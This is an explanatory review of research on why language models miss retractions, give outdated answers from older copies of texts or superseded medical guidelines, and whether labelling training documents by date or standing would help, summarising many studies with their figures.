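The date on which a developer copied Wikipedia affects what a language model can learn about a retraction. A copy made before editors repaired the article contains the claim with no warning. A later copy may contain the warning, or it may not mention the paper, because editors can often delete the citation instead. Deletion works well for human readers, but it leaves no text from which a model could learn that the journal withdrew the paper. If the corpus also includes older copies of the article, it still contains the claim.

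### ChatGPT's assessments of 217 papers

In *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model takes retractions into account when they are clearly relevant. From 56,705 papers listed as retracted or questionable, they picked those with the most attention from news outlets, Wikipedia and social media. After they removed papers without usable abstracts, 217 remained. Some of these had not been retracted and had only a correction or an "expression of concern", a formal warning from the journal. A few had only been criticized elsewhere.

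In September 2024 the researchers gave the title and abstract of each paper to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and asked it to grade the paper's quality. The grades followed the guidelines of the Research Excellence Framework, the United Kingdom's national assessment of university research, in which four stars means "world leading". Because the model's grades vary between attempts, they asked 30 times for each paper. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction, a correction or an ethical problem, and 73% of the papers had an average score between three and four stars.

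The knowledge cutoff of 1 October 2023 explains very little of this, because only 8 of the 217 papers drew their first serious public criticism after that date. A more important factor is that the prompt did not include a question about retraction, so the model may have had information that it did not use. Still, a human reviewer who knew that a journal had withdrawn a paper would hardly call it excellent without mentioning the withdrawal.

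For two further papers, the researchers had accidentally submitted a retraction notice as the abstract. These papers averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars, near the bottom of the scale. Two papers are very few, but the result suggests that the model marked papers down heavily when the notice was in its context, and not when it would have had to recall the retraction from training.

Thelwall and colleagues then took one main claim from each of 61 retracted papers, excluding papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, and asked the same model ten times whether each claim was true. The model described the claim as true or probably true in 44% of its 610 answers, consistent with research in 9.5%, and partly true in 13%, so 66% of the answers were positive. It described the claim as uncertain or controversial in another 11%. In the remaining 23%, it described the claim as not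 established, unsupported or false, though it called the claim false outright in only seven answers.

The 66% is not an error rate, because a retraction can remove the support for a claim without making it false, and some of the 61 claims may well be true. The researchers also did not ask about similar claims from sound papers, so we can't tell whether the retractions affected the answers. At least one positive answer was plainly wrong. The model affirmed that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, although the species rests on a single forged fossil and the paper about it was retracted in 2012.

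The model was more cautious about some medical claims. For five of them, it expressed doubt in all ten answers. Three of those five were about Covid-19 and involved ivermectin, face masks or vaccination. The model may have learned this caution from the large amount of public argument on these subjects, or OpenAI may have trained it to be careful with them. Either way, a model can give a suitably doubtful answer about a retracted claim without any record of the retraction.

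### Asking directly about retraction

In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models, which anyone can download, whether 161 papers from the earlier set had been retracted. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' knowledge cutoffs. The models answered without web access. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B described 29 of the papers as retracted (18%), Google's Gemma 3 27B described 25 (16%), and DeepSeek R1 70B described 19 (12%).

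All three models described the same 14 papers as retracted. If their answers had been unrelated, the expected overlap would have been about half a paper. For 125 of the 161 papers, no model recognised the retraction. Thelwall concludes that the correct answers came from something in the models' training data, which probably overlapped.

Whatever the models had learned about retractions was vague. Their detailed explanations for retractions were usually at least partly wrong. For a paper on superconductivity near room temperature, Gemma 3 cited fabrication and problems reproducing the data. According to the journal's notice, however, the paper misdescribed where the materials came from, how the team made its measurements and how it processed the data. Someone could guess an explanation like Gemma's just from knowing that the subject had caused a scandal.

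Thelwall also asked about 34,070 unretracted papers from eight journals. Given the title and abstract, the three models together produced 28 false alarms and 48,803 correct answers. Given the full text, they produced 55 false alarms and 48,977 correct answers, an error rate of 0.11%. Nearly 47,000 of the full-text questions got no answer or an answer in the wrong format, so the rate covers only about half of them. Some false alarms were elaborate. In one, the model invented a full retraction notice for a sound mathematics paper, naming the wrong journal and listing works the paper had supposedly copied.

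Because retractions are rare, a model that wrongly flags only 0.11% of sound papers can still be wrong in most of its warnings. Suppose that 1 paper in 500 has been retracted and that the model recognises 16% of those. Out of 100,000 papers, it correctly flags 32 of the 200 retracted ones and wrongly flags about 110 of the 99,800 sound ones, so fewer than a quarter of its warnings are correct. Its negative answers are even less informative, because a "no" lowers the chance that a paper has been retracted only from 0.20% to 0.17%. The results would probably be worse for ordinary papers, since the 16% comes from papers whose retractions were widely reported.

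### What a "no" leaves unclear

The figures of 12% to 18% may understate what the three models had learned, because of how the question was worded. Thelwall told the models to answer "from its title and abstract" and then asked, "Has the article below been retracted (y/n)?" In many replies, the models took this literally, as a request to look for a retraction in the supplied text. A typical reply was "The provided text does not indicate the article has been retracted." That is correct about the abstract, but it doesn't show whether the model had learned of the retraction in training.

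A "no" could therefore have several causes. The model may never have learned of the retraction. It may have learned of it from a source such as a news story but been unable to connect the story to the paper's title and abstract, a possibility Thelwall also raises. Or it may have been able to make the connection but followed the instruction to use the text it had. The required format also did not allow "I don't know". Because most papers are never retracted, a model with no information about a paper would most often be right if it answered "no".

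The control papers were ordinary articles from journals such as *Molecules* and *Agronomy*, while the retracted papers were among the most talked-about in science. A model that answered "yes" whenever an abstract made a sensational claim would catch some of the retracted papers and wrongly flag few of the ordinary ones. A clearer test would give the title and authors without the abstract, ask what happened to the paper after publication, and accept "I don't know" as an answer. It would also include equally famous papers that are still in good standing.

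The models were not identifying retracted papers by finding their mistakes. In a follow-up, Thelwall gave them the full text of the control papers and asked whether the research methods had any clear errors. Depending on the model and the journal, the answer was yes for between 58% and nearly 100% of the papers with a usable answer. He checked some of these claims by hand and found that a number were wrong, while others concerned slips such as a missing decimal point.

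### Guilt by association

Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test that used a better-matched set of sound papers. Konradin Metze of the State University of Campinas in Brazil and his colleagues asked 21 chatbots, including ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, which of 132 papers had been retracted. Fifty were the most cited retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, the German researcher with the most retractions on Retraction Watch's list. Fifty were his most cited papers that had not been retracted, and 32 were by other people called J. Boldt.

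On average, the chatbots found fewer than half of the retracted papers. They also wrongly flagged almost 18% of Boldt's unretracted papers, but only about 4.5% of the papers by his namesakes. On these averages, at least a quarter of all the papers they flagged had not been retracted. The gap between those two rates suggests that the chatbots were judging papers partly by the author's reputation or subject rather than by each paper's status. That is a reasonable way to estimate how far to trust an unfamiliar paper by Boldt, but it doesn't replace checking whether the paper has been retracted. The false alarm rate in Thelwall's study was 0.11%, probably in large part because he chose uncontroversial papers.

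Metze's team retested seven of the chatbots after three months, using the original prompt and a shorter one. This time some answers hedged, describing a paper as "worth double-checking" or "high-risk". Metze considers such answers useless in practice. When a model has weak evidence, they are at least more honest than a flat yes or no, but the user still has to do all the checking.

### When the model has to find the paper

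People ask chatbots for research on a subject more often than they ask whether a particular paper has been retracted. According to Retraction Watch, a study in the *Journal of Advanced Research* in May 2025 found that chatbots used material from retracted papers in their answers. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured how often chatbots do this and how often they include a warning. They turned the conclusions of 93 retracted papers on stem cells into questions of the form "Which study concludes that…?" and asked three chatbots each question.

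| Model | Based its answer on a retracted paper | Noted the retraction | Invented a reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 74 of 93 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 of 93 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 of 93 | 0 | 82 |

Each question described one specific retracted paper, so using that paper was acceptable, but failing to mention the retraction was a mistake. When they used a retracted paper, ChatGPT noted the retraction about 62% of the time and Grok 3 about 46%. DeepSeek hardly ever mentioned a retraction, but only because it hardly ever found the paper. It usually made up a plausible title instead, which can mislead a reader just as badly.

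These rates are far higher than the 12% to 18% in Thelwall's test, and web search may explain much of the difference. ChatGPT linked to articles in some of its answers, so it was probably searching the web. Yao and colleagues collected their papers by searching the medical database PubMed for titles containing "retracted" or "retraction", so a chatbot that found the same record would have found the word in the title.

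The researchers also asked about 20 papers that had not been retracted, from the same journals and years as the first 20 retracted ones, and none of the chatbots called any of them retracted. Twenty papers are too few to show that false alarms are rare, because a model that wrongly flagged 5% of unretracted papers would still make no mistakes on a set of 20 about a third of the time.

### Newer models

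The tests so far used models available by the summer of 2025. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Hammer, 2026) reports tests of nine free tools between June and September 2025, including one slightly newer model, ChatGPT 5. The researchers used 15 retracted papers: the ten most cited and the five most recently retracted as of 23 May 2025. For each paper, they requested an overview of its subject, a list of relevant articles, and a summary of the paper, then asked whether it had been retracted and why.

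ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Claude did so for 7, ChatGPT 4 and Gemini for 6 each, Perplexity for 5 and Microsoft Copilot for 4. Three tools sold specifically for research did so for none. An answer that called a paper "heavily criticized" without saying that it had been retracted counted as wrong, but a tool could pass the first two questions by not mentioning the retracted paper at all. With only 15 papers, the differences between the leading chatbots mean little.

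The overviews are the most worrying result for ordinary users, who may not think to ask about retraction. ChatGPT 5's overviews included a retracted paper without a warning for 3 of the 15 papers, and Claude's and Perplexity's did so for 6 each. ChatGPT 5 could often identify a retraction when asked, but it did not always mention one unprompted.

Models have improved a lot since September 2025, and those released in late 2026 may do much better on all of these tests. *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (McIntosh and Agrawal, 2026) gives two more recent examples but does not specify the version of ChatGPT used. When asked for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste, ChatGPT recommended a paper by Brian Wansink, a food researcher formerly at Cornell University, as "the most directly relevant" study. It did not mention that the journal had retracted the paper in April 2017.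 When asked for a trustworthy article on how TIGIT, a molecule involved in immune responses, works, it offered a 2015 paper as the "one authoritative citation", although the journal had retracted it for falsified data in July 2024.

Both requests used the word "trustworthy", so the user was asking about the papers' standing. Two examples show that the failure still occurs but not how often, and McIntosh and Agrawal do not report how many other questions they tried. The failure matters more when software does research with little supervision. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that such a system can generate and evaluate hundreds or thousands of hypotheses before slower corrections, such as failed replications and retractions, catch up. Chauhan proposes that tests of these systems score whether they account for retractions.

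## Why do models answer from an older version of what was written?

By the time an author disowns an essay, other people have often copied, quoted and summarised it for years, while the disavowal may appear on a single page. A model trained on all this text gets far more practice predicting the old view than predicting the disavowal. Repetition is the simplest and best-measured reason why models answer from an older version. Some models have learned the newer version and still give the older one, so repetition isn't the only reason.

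### Repetition in the training corpus

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how closely a model's recall of a fact tracks how often that fact appears in its training data. They asked OLMo-7B, an open model trained on the Dolma corpus, for 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in each of 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the documents in Dolma that contain both the subject and the answer ("France" and "Paris"). After the model had trained on about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation between the logarithm of this count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.93, where 1 is a perfect straight line. On this logarithmic scale, going from 10 documents to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

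The trend is much less useful for predicting individual facts. Liu and colleagues looked for the best rule of the form "the model will recall a fact if at least N documents mention it". In English the best N was 108, and the rule was right for 82% of the facts. But the model recalled roughly 80% of the English facts, so always predicting success would be nearly as accurate. In Spanish the best rule was right only 60% of the time. The model also recalled some facts that are rare in other languages, mainly because the English version is common. *LMEnt* (2025), which follows facts through training, reports that models forgot some facts that had come up more than a thousand times and learned some that had come up fewer than ten.

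France has only one capital, so this experiment didn't test a corpus with two competing versions. If the same pattern holds there, most repudiations are at a disadvantage both because they are few and because a document adds to the count only if it contains both the subject and the answer. Yudkowsky's homepage notice disowns years of writing without naming any claim, so it adds nothing to the count for any of his later opinions. A model has much more to learn from when an author explains the new view at length and readers then discuss it.

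In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) tested eight models on 512 medical questions for which the verdict had changed between versions of a Cochrane review. Cochrane updates its reviews of medical evidence as new trials appear. In 2011, for example, reviewers found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children, but by 2019 they had concluded that the drugs may help a little. The models had to answer each question with "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and they gave the outdated verdict 32% to 41% of the time.

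A model guessing among three verdicts would pick the outdated one a third of the time, so that range is less alarming than it sounds. It is better to compare each model's scores against the outdated and latest verdicts. Six of the eight models matched the outdated verdicts better, but always by less than five points. Vladika and colleagues also searched Dolma for the titles of the reviews and found that older reviews come up more often, as the repetition account predicts. Yet OLMo 2, the model they link to this corpus, was one of the two that matched the latest verdicts better. Repetition probably makes an old verdict easier to learn, but it doesn't determine which verdict a model gives.

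Models also do worse on recent facts outside medicine. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) reports lower scores on French quiz questions about the 2000s to 2020s than on historical or timeless ones. It suggests that encyclopedias and teaching materials repeat the older facts more often.

### Old copies in new collections

A developer can download the latest edition of Wikipedia and still train a model mostly on old versions of its articles. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source that a model matches best. This date can be years earlier than the developer's stated knowledge cutoff.

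Their method relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text:

perplexity(x) = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ).

Perplexity is the training loss from the first section, averaged over the T tokens of the text and then exponentiated. A perplexity of 20 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. If a model has trained on many copies of one version of an article, its perplexity on that version should be lower than on other versions.

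Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles, from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of results for each month, and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. The low point is often broad, so the cutoff is better treated as a period than as an exact date.

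The training data for one model, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best predicted versions from around the middle of 2019. Researchers who searched the data found that over 80% of the copies of Wikipedia articles were from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use heavily. A Common Crawl collection from 2023 contains many pages that reproduce much older text. Developers run software to remove duplicates, but it misses copies that differ only in details such as spacing or citation numbers. Another training set excluded wikipedia.org entirely but still contained Wikipedia text from other websites.

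Repetition can also help a newer version. The Pile, an earlier training set, deliberately included its March 2020 Wikipedia download three times, and models trained on it had a sharp low point in that month. In models trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, the low point disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier. Removing duplicates can therefore make a model more out of date if it removes extra copies of the current version but misses copies of older versions elsewhere on the web.

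The same thing can happen to an essay. If its author adds a disavowal at the top of the page in 2020, a web collection from 2023 may contain one copy of the new page and several older copies without the disavowal. Nobody appears to have measured effective cutoffs for individual authors' websites.

In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) repeated the Wikipedia test on newer models. They obtained a date of May 2019 for Llama 3.1 8B and September 2018 for OLMo2-7B, although the training data for both models runs to December 2023. They regard perplexity as a poor way to date the end of training data, since its estimates for 13 models were wrong by 2.71 years on average. But a model can learn about events of 2023 and still match the 2019 wording of an article most closely, so the early dates may be correct for Wikipedia.

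Other tests use questions about events instead of comparing versions of a text, and their results vary by developer. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, *LLMLagBench* (2025) puts the end of reliable knowledge at September 2023, against a declared cutoff of July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021. Some stated dates are too early instead, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months past them. Developers may have become more accurate. According to *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests financial knowledge, official and measured dates nearly match for recent Claude and Gemini models, and OpenAI's official dates are slightly conservative. Even an accurate cutoff only shows how recent a model's latest information is, not which version of an older text the model learned best.

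### Newer answers that models have learned but do not give

A model may give an outdated answer even though it has learned the newer one. In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested four small models on 8,746 changes of office, such as one head of state or chief executive succeeding another. When the question had no date, the models gave the earlier holder a higher probability than the later one in 53–54% of cases. Many of these were gaps in knowledge, so the researchers kept only the cases in which a model gave the later holder a reasonable probability once the question included a date. In 4–10% of those cases, the model had learned the newer name but preferred the older one. Beginning the prompt with a date reversed that preference 61–81% of the time.

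The problem was much more common in a test of recent large models. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, asked 67 models which province various old addresses belong to. At least 20 of the models had learned of the reform, in the sense that they named the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned it. When the question mentioned neither the reform nor a date, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone in at most 11% of their answers. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than most, at 52%. Adding "as of" and a recent month led six models to answer correctly every time.

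Using an old address in a question partly prompts an old answer, so Phan and Nguyen also asked about wards, the local units within a province, by their new names. For 120 names that were also in use before the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 put the new province first in 85–93% of their answers, which suggests that they had been following the wording of the earlier question. A DeepSeek model still gave the old province 82% of the time. Phan and Nguyen suggest that models may answer from the old map because the web contains so much more text about it, but they did not examine any training data, and their experiment cannot confirm this.

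The same preference for older answers may explain some of the missed retractions in the previous section. Changes in officeholders or provincial borders are easier to handle than changes of mind, though, because a date alone settles which answer is correct. Nobody appears to have tested whether adding a date makes models switch from an author's old opinion to the new one.

### Revised medical guidelines

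Clinical guidelines are perhaps the closest well-studied parallel to an author's change of view. A medical society publishes recommendations and replaces some of them years later. Both versions stay in the literature, and doctors have reasons to ask about either one. For instance, someone reviewing a patient's treatment from 2018 needs to know what the guideline recommended then.

Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built a test called TempoMed-Bench from such revisions. They started with about 23,000 papers from a public medical archive and linked guidelines by the same organisation on the same topic into 3,411 sequences. Where they had the full text of both versions, they looked for recommendations that had clearly changed, which gave 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question offers the current advice, the outdated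 advice, two plausible but wrong alternatives and "I don't know". Language models extracted the differences, checked them and wrote the questions, so some may be faulty.

GPT-5 chose the current advice 70.7% of the time, the outdated advice 15.1% of the time, and one of the two invented alternatives 2.9% of the time, so most of its wrong answers had once been guideline advice. It chose "I don't know" in 2.5% of cases and gave no valid answer in the remaining 8.9%. Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, chose the current advice 53.6% of the time and the outdated advice 27.1%.

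When GPT-4o chose one of the two real recommendations, it chose the current one in 86% of cases, compared with 82% for GPT-5. Only 45.0% of all its answers matched the current guideline, far fewer than GPT-5's, but it answered "I don't know" 36.7% of the time and gave the outdated advice only 7.6% of the time.

Accuracy fell at a roughly steady rate as guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because other papers have had more time to cite the older guidelines. Old copies in the training data would also help make the decline gradual. A doctor therefore can't assume that a model follows a guideline just because it was published before the cutoff.

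To test whether models know outdated advice better than current advice, the researchers replaced the year in each question with the year of the older guideline, which made the formerly outdated option correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of the same models' scores on current advice. The models mostly favoured the newer recommendation, contrary to what repetition alone would lead us to expect, and had trouble setting it aside when the question was about the past.

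In a further test, the researchers took guidelines with exactly two versions and asked whether the old and new recommendations were in force in each year from 2000 to 2026. A model with a correct timeline would accept the old advice up to the revision and the new advice from then on. GPT-5 did this in only 3.6% of cases, and three smaller models never did. In 12.7% of cases, GPT-5 accepted the new advice and rejected the old for every year, including years before the new advice existed. In 78.2%, its answers followed none of the patterns the researchers had defined, though the test is strict, because one stray answer among the 27 years is enough to break a pattern.

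Searching the medical literature should help, since the guidelines are available online. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 two search agents, programs that look up documents and pass them to the model. The scores without search differ somewhat from those in the main test.

| Model and search agent | Correct on current guideline | Correct on older guideline |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no search | 78.1% | 27.4% |
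| GPT-4.1 with ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 with Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5, no search | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 with ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 with Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The search agent's largest gain was 14 points, for GPT-5 on older guidelines, and GPT-5 still answered barely half of those questions correctly. In two of the four comparisons on current guidelines, the agent made the model slightly worse. In one failure the researchers describe, the agent found the right guideline, but a web search added other documents that may have contradicted it, and the model answered incorrectly.

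### Losing the history

The guideline results show that a model can repeat a view its author has dropped, which misleads readers who want the author's current view. It can also learn the new view and lose track of the old one, which misleads those who want the earlier one.

Guan and colleagues suggest that models may forget older recommendations during training. Their test can't distinguish this from the possibility that a model has learned both recommendations but not which year each belongs to.

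Models do forget earlier facts when developers train new ones into a finished model. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned one fact and then ten others. When the training for the ten later facts repeated the same statements, the model then answered questions about the first fact correctly only 8–9% of the time, compared with 44–48% when the training used varied examples. Even after a model stopped answering questions about the earlier fact, it sometimes still gave the original statement a higher probability than it had before learning it, which shows that a trace of the fact remained but the model could no longer use it in its answers.

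A developer who trains a model heavily on authors' current opinions might therefore fix the first mistake but cause the second. A test that covers only current opinions would not reveal the second mistake.

### Traces of time inside models

Researchers have found that models contain a rough estimate of the current year, traces of the order in which they learned things, and components that help match facts to years. Any of these could help a model distinguish versions of a text, but none records when the author wrote each version.

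In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that handle questions such as "In 2004, who was the president of South Korea?" They focused on attention heads, small components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In each of three models, they found one or two heads that mattered for facts tied to a year but hardly at all for timeless facts. These heads responded to "In 2004" and also to indirect descriptions, such as the year Athens hosted the Summer Olympics.

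When the researchers switched these heads off, the average probability of the correct answer to dated questions fell from 29.7% to 25.6% in Llama 2, from 22.4% to 19.8% in Qwen 1.5 and from 35.4% to 26.0% in Phi-3. For timeless facts, it changed by less than one percentage point. The models kept most of their ability on dated questions, so they must also rely heavily on other components. The models confused one president with another most often around the years when a new president took office.

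Hossain and colleagues found that the choice between an older and a newer fact depends heavily on a model's later layers, the last stages of its calculation. They ran the same question with and without a date, then copied the internal state of a single layer, at the last token, from the dated run into the undated one. At the most effective layer, this switched the answer in 72–85% of conflicts between an older and a newer fact. The experiment tested the effect of a year stated in the question, so its result applies to an author's opinions only if the model has learned which opinion belongs to which year.

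A model might also prefer recent views if it had a firm estimate of the current year. To see whether models have one, van Adrichem and colleagues compared two ways of measuring it. The first uses verb tense. A model should continue "In 1960 there" with "was", but with "will" if the year is far enough in the future. The estimate is the first year for which the present and future forms are more probable than the past. Across 13 models tested before any assistant training, this year was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the training data. The second way is to ask the model for the year. A small OLMo 2 model gave widely scattered answers before assistant training and consistently answered 2023 afterwards.

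The two measures agreed after assistant training, but they depended on different parts of the model. The researchers told a version of the small OLMo 2 model what year it was, trying 351 years. When asked, it gave the new year 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched only 1.7% of the time. Larger models did not reliably do better. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, shifted its verb tenses to the right year for 53% of the target years, but Qwen3.5-9B did so for only about 1%. A model can thus state today's date correctly while other parts of its language use remain tied to the period of its training data. Phan and Nguyen saw something similar with the Vietnamese provinces. When 12 models answered without step-by-step reasoning, 10 of them still gave only the old province in 68–100% of answers, even with today's date in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede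 a conversation).

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, found evidence that a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, reflect the order in which it was trained on facts. They trained a small Llama model in six stages on facts about famous people, replacing the names with random strings so that the model could not use what it had already learned. They then asked it about these strings and averaged the activations for each stage. Plotted in two dimensions, the six averages lay almost on a straight line, in the order of training. A simple classifier could tell from the activations whether a name came from the first or the last stage with about 90% accuracy. After extra training on the task, a model that had learned names in two stages could itself report the right stage about 80% of the time.

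The trace mainly reflects how recently the model trained on something. When the researchers repeated an earlier stage at the end of training, its names moved to the "most recent" end of the line. Thirty more rounds of training on all six stages mixed together weakened the trace, but the classifier was still right about 63% of the time.

The trace was much weaker in the situation that most resembles a change of mind. An author's earlier and later statements are usually about the same subject, so a model would have to date the statements rather than the subject. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this by putting every name in both stages, with different questions about it in each. The classifier then identified a question's stage correctly only about 60% of the time, and after mixed training it could not distinguish the stages at all. The experiments used small models and artificial data,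 and the researchers found no evidence that models use the trace when answering ordinary questions.

To tell which view came last, a model would need to learn when the author wrote each text, and many copies leave that out. Even a perfect record of training order would not supply it, because developers usually shuffle the corpus. A model may train on an author's repudiation from 2015 before it trains on the essay from 1998, which would make the essay look more recent. Sorting web pages by collection date would not help either, since someone may have reposted the essay in 2020.

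## Would labelling documents by date and standing during training help?

Many copies of an essay lack both its date and its author's later disavowal. A developer could add this information in a label at the top of each document before training. Researchers call this metadata conditioning, and they have tried it with web addresses, dates, countries and quality scores. The labels mostly help when the prompt also includes one. No published experiment seems to have labelled documents by standing, so the case for doing so rests on these related results.

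### What a label changes

In ordinary training, a model learns p(text), the probability of a text by itself. With metadata conditioning, it learns p(text | metadata), the probability of the text given some facts about it. The training loss from the first section becomes

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where c is the label. The sum usually covers only the document's own tokens, so the model practises using the label but not predicting it.

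In the first section's example, a corpus contained a passage from the French directive three times with "one" year and once with "two", and the loss was lowest when the model gave "one" a probability of three quarters. Suppose the developer labels the first three copies "as first published" and the fourth "corrected". The model can now predict "one" after the first label and "two" after the second. But users don't normally put a label in front of their questions. Without one, the model's best prediction is an average over the labels the text might have had,

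p(text) = Σ_c p(text | c) p(c),

which puts "one" back at three quarters. The label helps the model keep the two versions apart, but the model still needs some sign of which version the user wants.

Training with dates goes back to work by Dhingra and colleagues in 2022. They put a timestamp before each stretch of text while training T5, a Google language model, according to *TiMoE* (Faro, Fan and colleagues, 2025). The model could then take account of when a text was written, and developers could update it with newer dated text. Dhingra and colleagues also wrote test questions about facts that change over time, according to *ChronoState* (2026).

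### Web addresses as labels

Gao, Wettig and colleagues introduced the best-known method of labelling training documents, MeCo ("metadata conditioning then cooldown"), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (January 2025). For the first 90% of training, each document begins with the domain name of the website it came from, such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". For the last 10%, the cooldown, the documents have no labels.

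The second phase, a cooldown on plain text, is necessary because people don't type a web address before asking a question. A model trained only on labelled documents averaged 50.3% on ten tests of knowledge and reasoning when the labels were missing, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. With the cooldown, the average rose to 56.7%. Mixing in the same share of plain text throughout training worked nearly as well, at 56.4%.

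These models had 1.6 billion parameters and trained on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same 56.7%, so MeCo used a third less data. Scores rose by 5.2 points on a test of elementary science but fell by 1.6 points on one about social situations. Gao and colleagues trained each model only once because of the cost.

The models learned to answer differently depending on the apparent source. On a test of common sense, the MeCo model scored 54.7% with no web address in the prompt, 60.9% after the address of a trivia website, and 53.6% after the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. A developer would want a label giving a document's standing to have a similar effect.

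However, the meaning of the labels contributed little to the overall gain. When Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, the average was still 56.7%. The model apparently benefited from learning which documents belonged together. A "disowned" label might likewise teach a model only that the labelled documents form a group, and the model would have to learn from other texts what belonging to that group implies.

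Other researchers have had mixed results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found no benefit from MeCo with different training data and test software, but a variant that used full web addresses and mixed in unlabelled text throughout did help. A model trained this way on 60 billion tokens matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The speedup appeared only when each test question came with five worked examples. In that setting the average score rose from 46.7% to 47.8%, compared with a rise of 0.2 points without the examples. Labels for quality or topic didn't speed up training, and adding a quality score to the address removed the address's benefit.

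How finely a label divides the documents also matters. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found no gain from quality scores with three levels, but a gain of 0.6 points from scores at least ten times finer. Standing has only a few possible values, so labelling it probably wouldn't make a model learn faster in general. But the purpose of the label would be to help a model tell which of two views an author still holds, and none of these tests measured that.

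The same researchers also put labels at the end of documents and trained the model to predict them from the text. The three-level quality score gave a small gain there, though it had not helped at the start. A label for a paper's standing, also placed at the end, would train the model to judge that standing from the paper's text, which is roughly what Thelwall asked models to do with retracted papers.

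### When labels make a model worse

Labels can also do harm, as Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues showed with artificial languages in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). They generated strings of symbols from 32 related grammars, each defined by five choices between two sets of rules. A label could reveal some or all of these choices. Half of the training strings had labels and half had blanks in their place. They then gave each model the start of a new, unlabelled string and checked whether the model could complete it grammatically.

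| Choices revealed by the labels | 5 symbols shown | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| Three of five | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| All five | 0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

With only five symbols to go on, the models that had trained with detailed labels almost always failed. With ten or more, the models with three labels did slightly better than the model with none. Higuchi and colleagues explain this by splitting the prediction into two parts:

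p(y | x) = Σⱼ p(y | x, j) p(j | x).

x is the beginning of the string, y is the rest and j is the label. The first factor is the skill of continuing a string once the grammar is known, which labels make easier to learn. The second is the skill of working out the grammar from the string, which the model practises less because the label often reveals the grammar during training. This weakness hardly matters when a long beginning makes the grammar obvious, but the model guesses badly when the beginning is short. The average training loss was almost the same with and without labels, so a developer who watched only the loss would miss the problem.

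Questions to chatbots tend to be short, and one like "What does Yudkowsky think about AI?" doesn't mention a particular text or year. A document's standing is also harder to work out than its grammar or website, and a longer prompt may not help. A page from Wikipedia usually reads like Wikipedia, but an essay's words don't change when its author disowns it. At best, the model could guess the standing from the author and the date. A developer can avoid the guess by putting the label in the prompt, but only if someone has already looked up the standing.

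### Several right answers

An author's old and new opinions are a little like facts that differ between countries, since each is the right answer to some version of the question. In *MAPLE* (January 2026), Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos trained models on news articles labelled with their web address, country and continent. Their test includes 1,700 questions whose answers depend on a country the question doesn't name, such as which agency releases census figures. The researchers asked each question twice, with a different country in the label each time. To pass, a model had to shift towards the locally correct answer both times.

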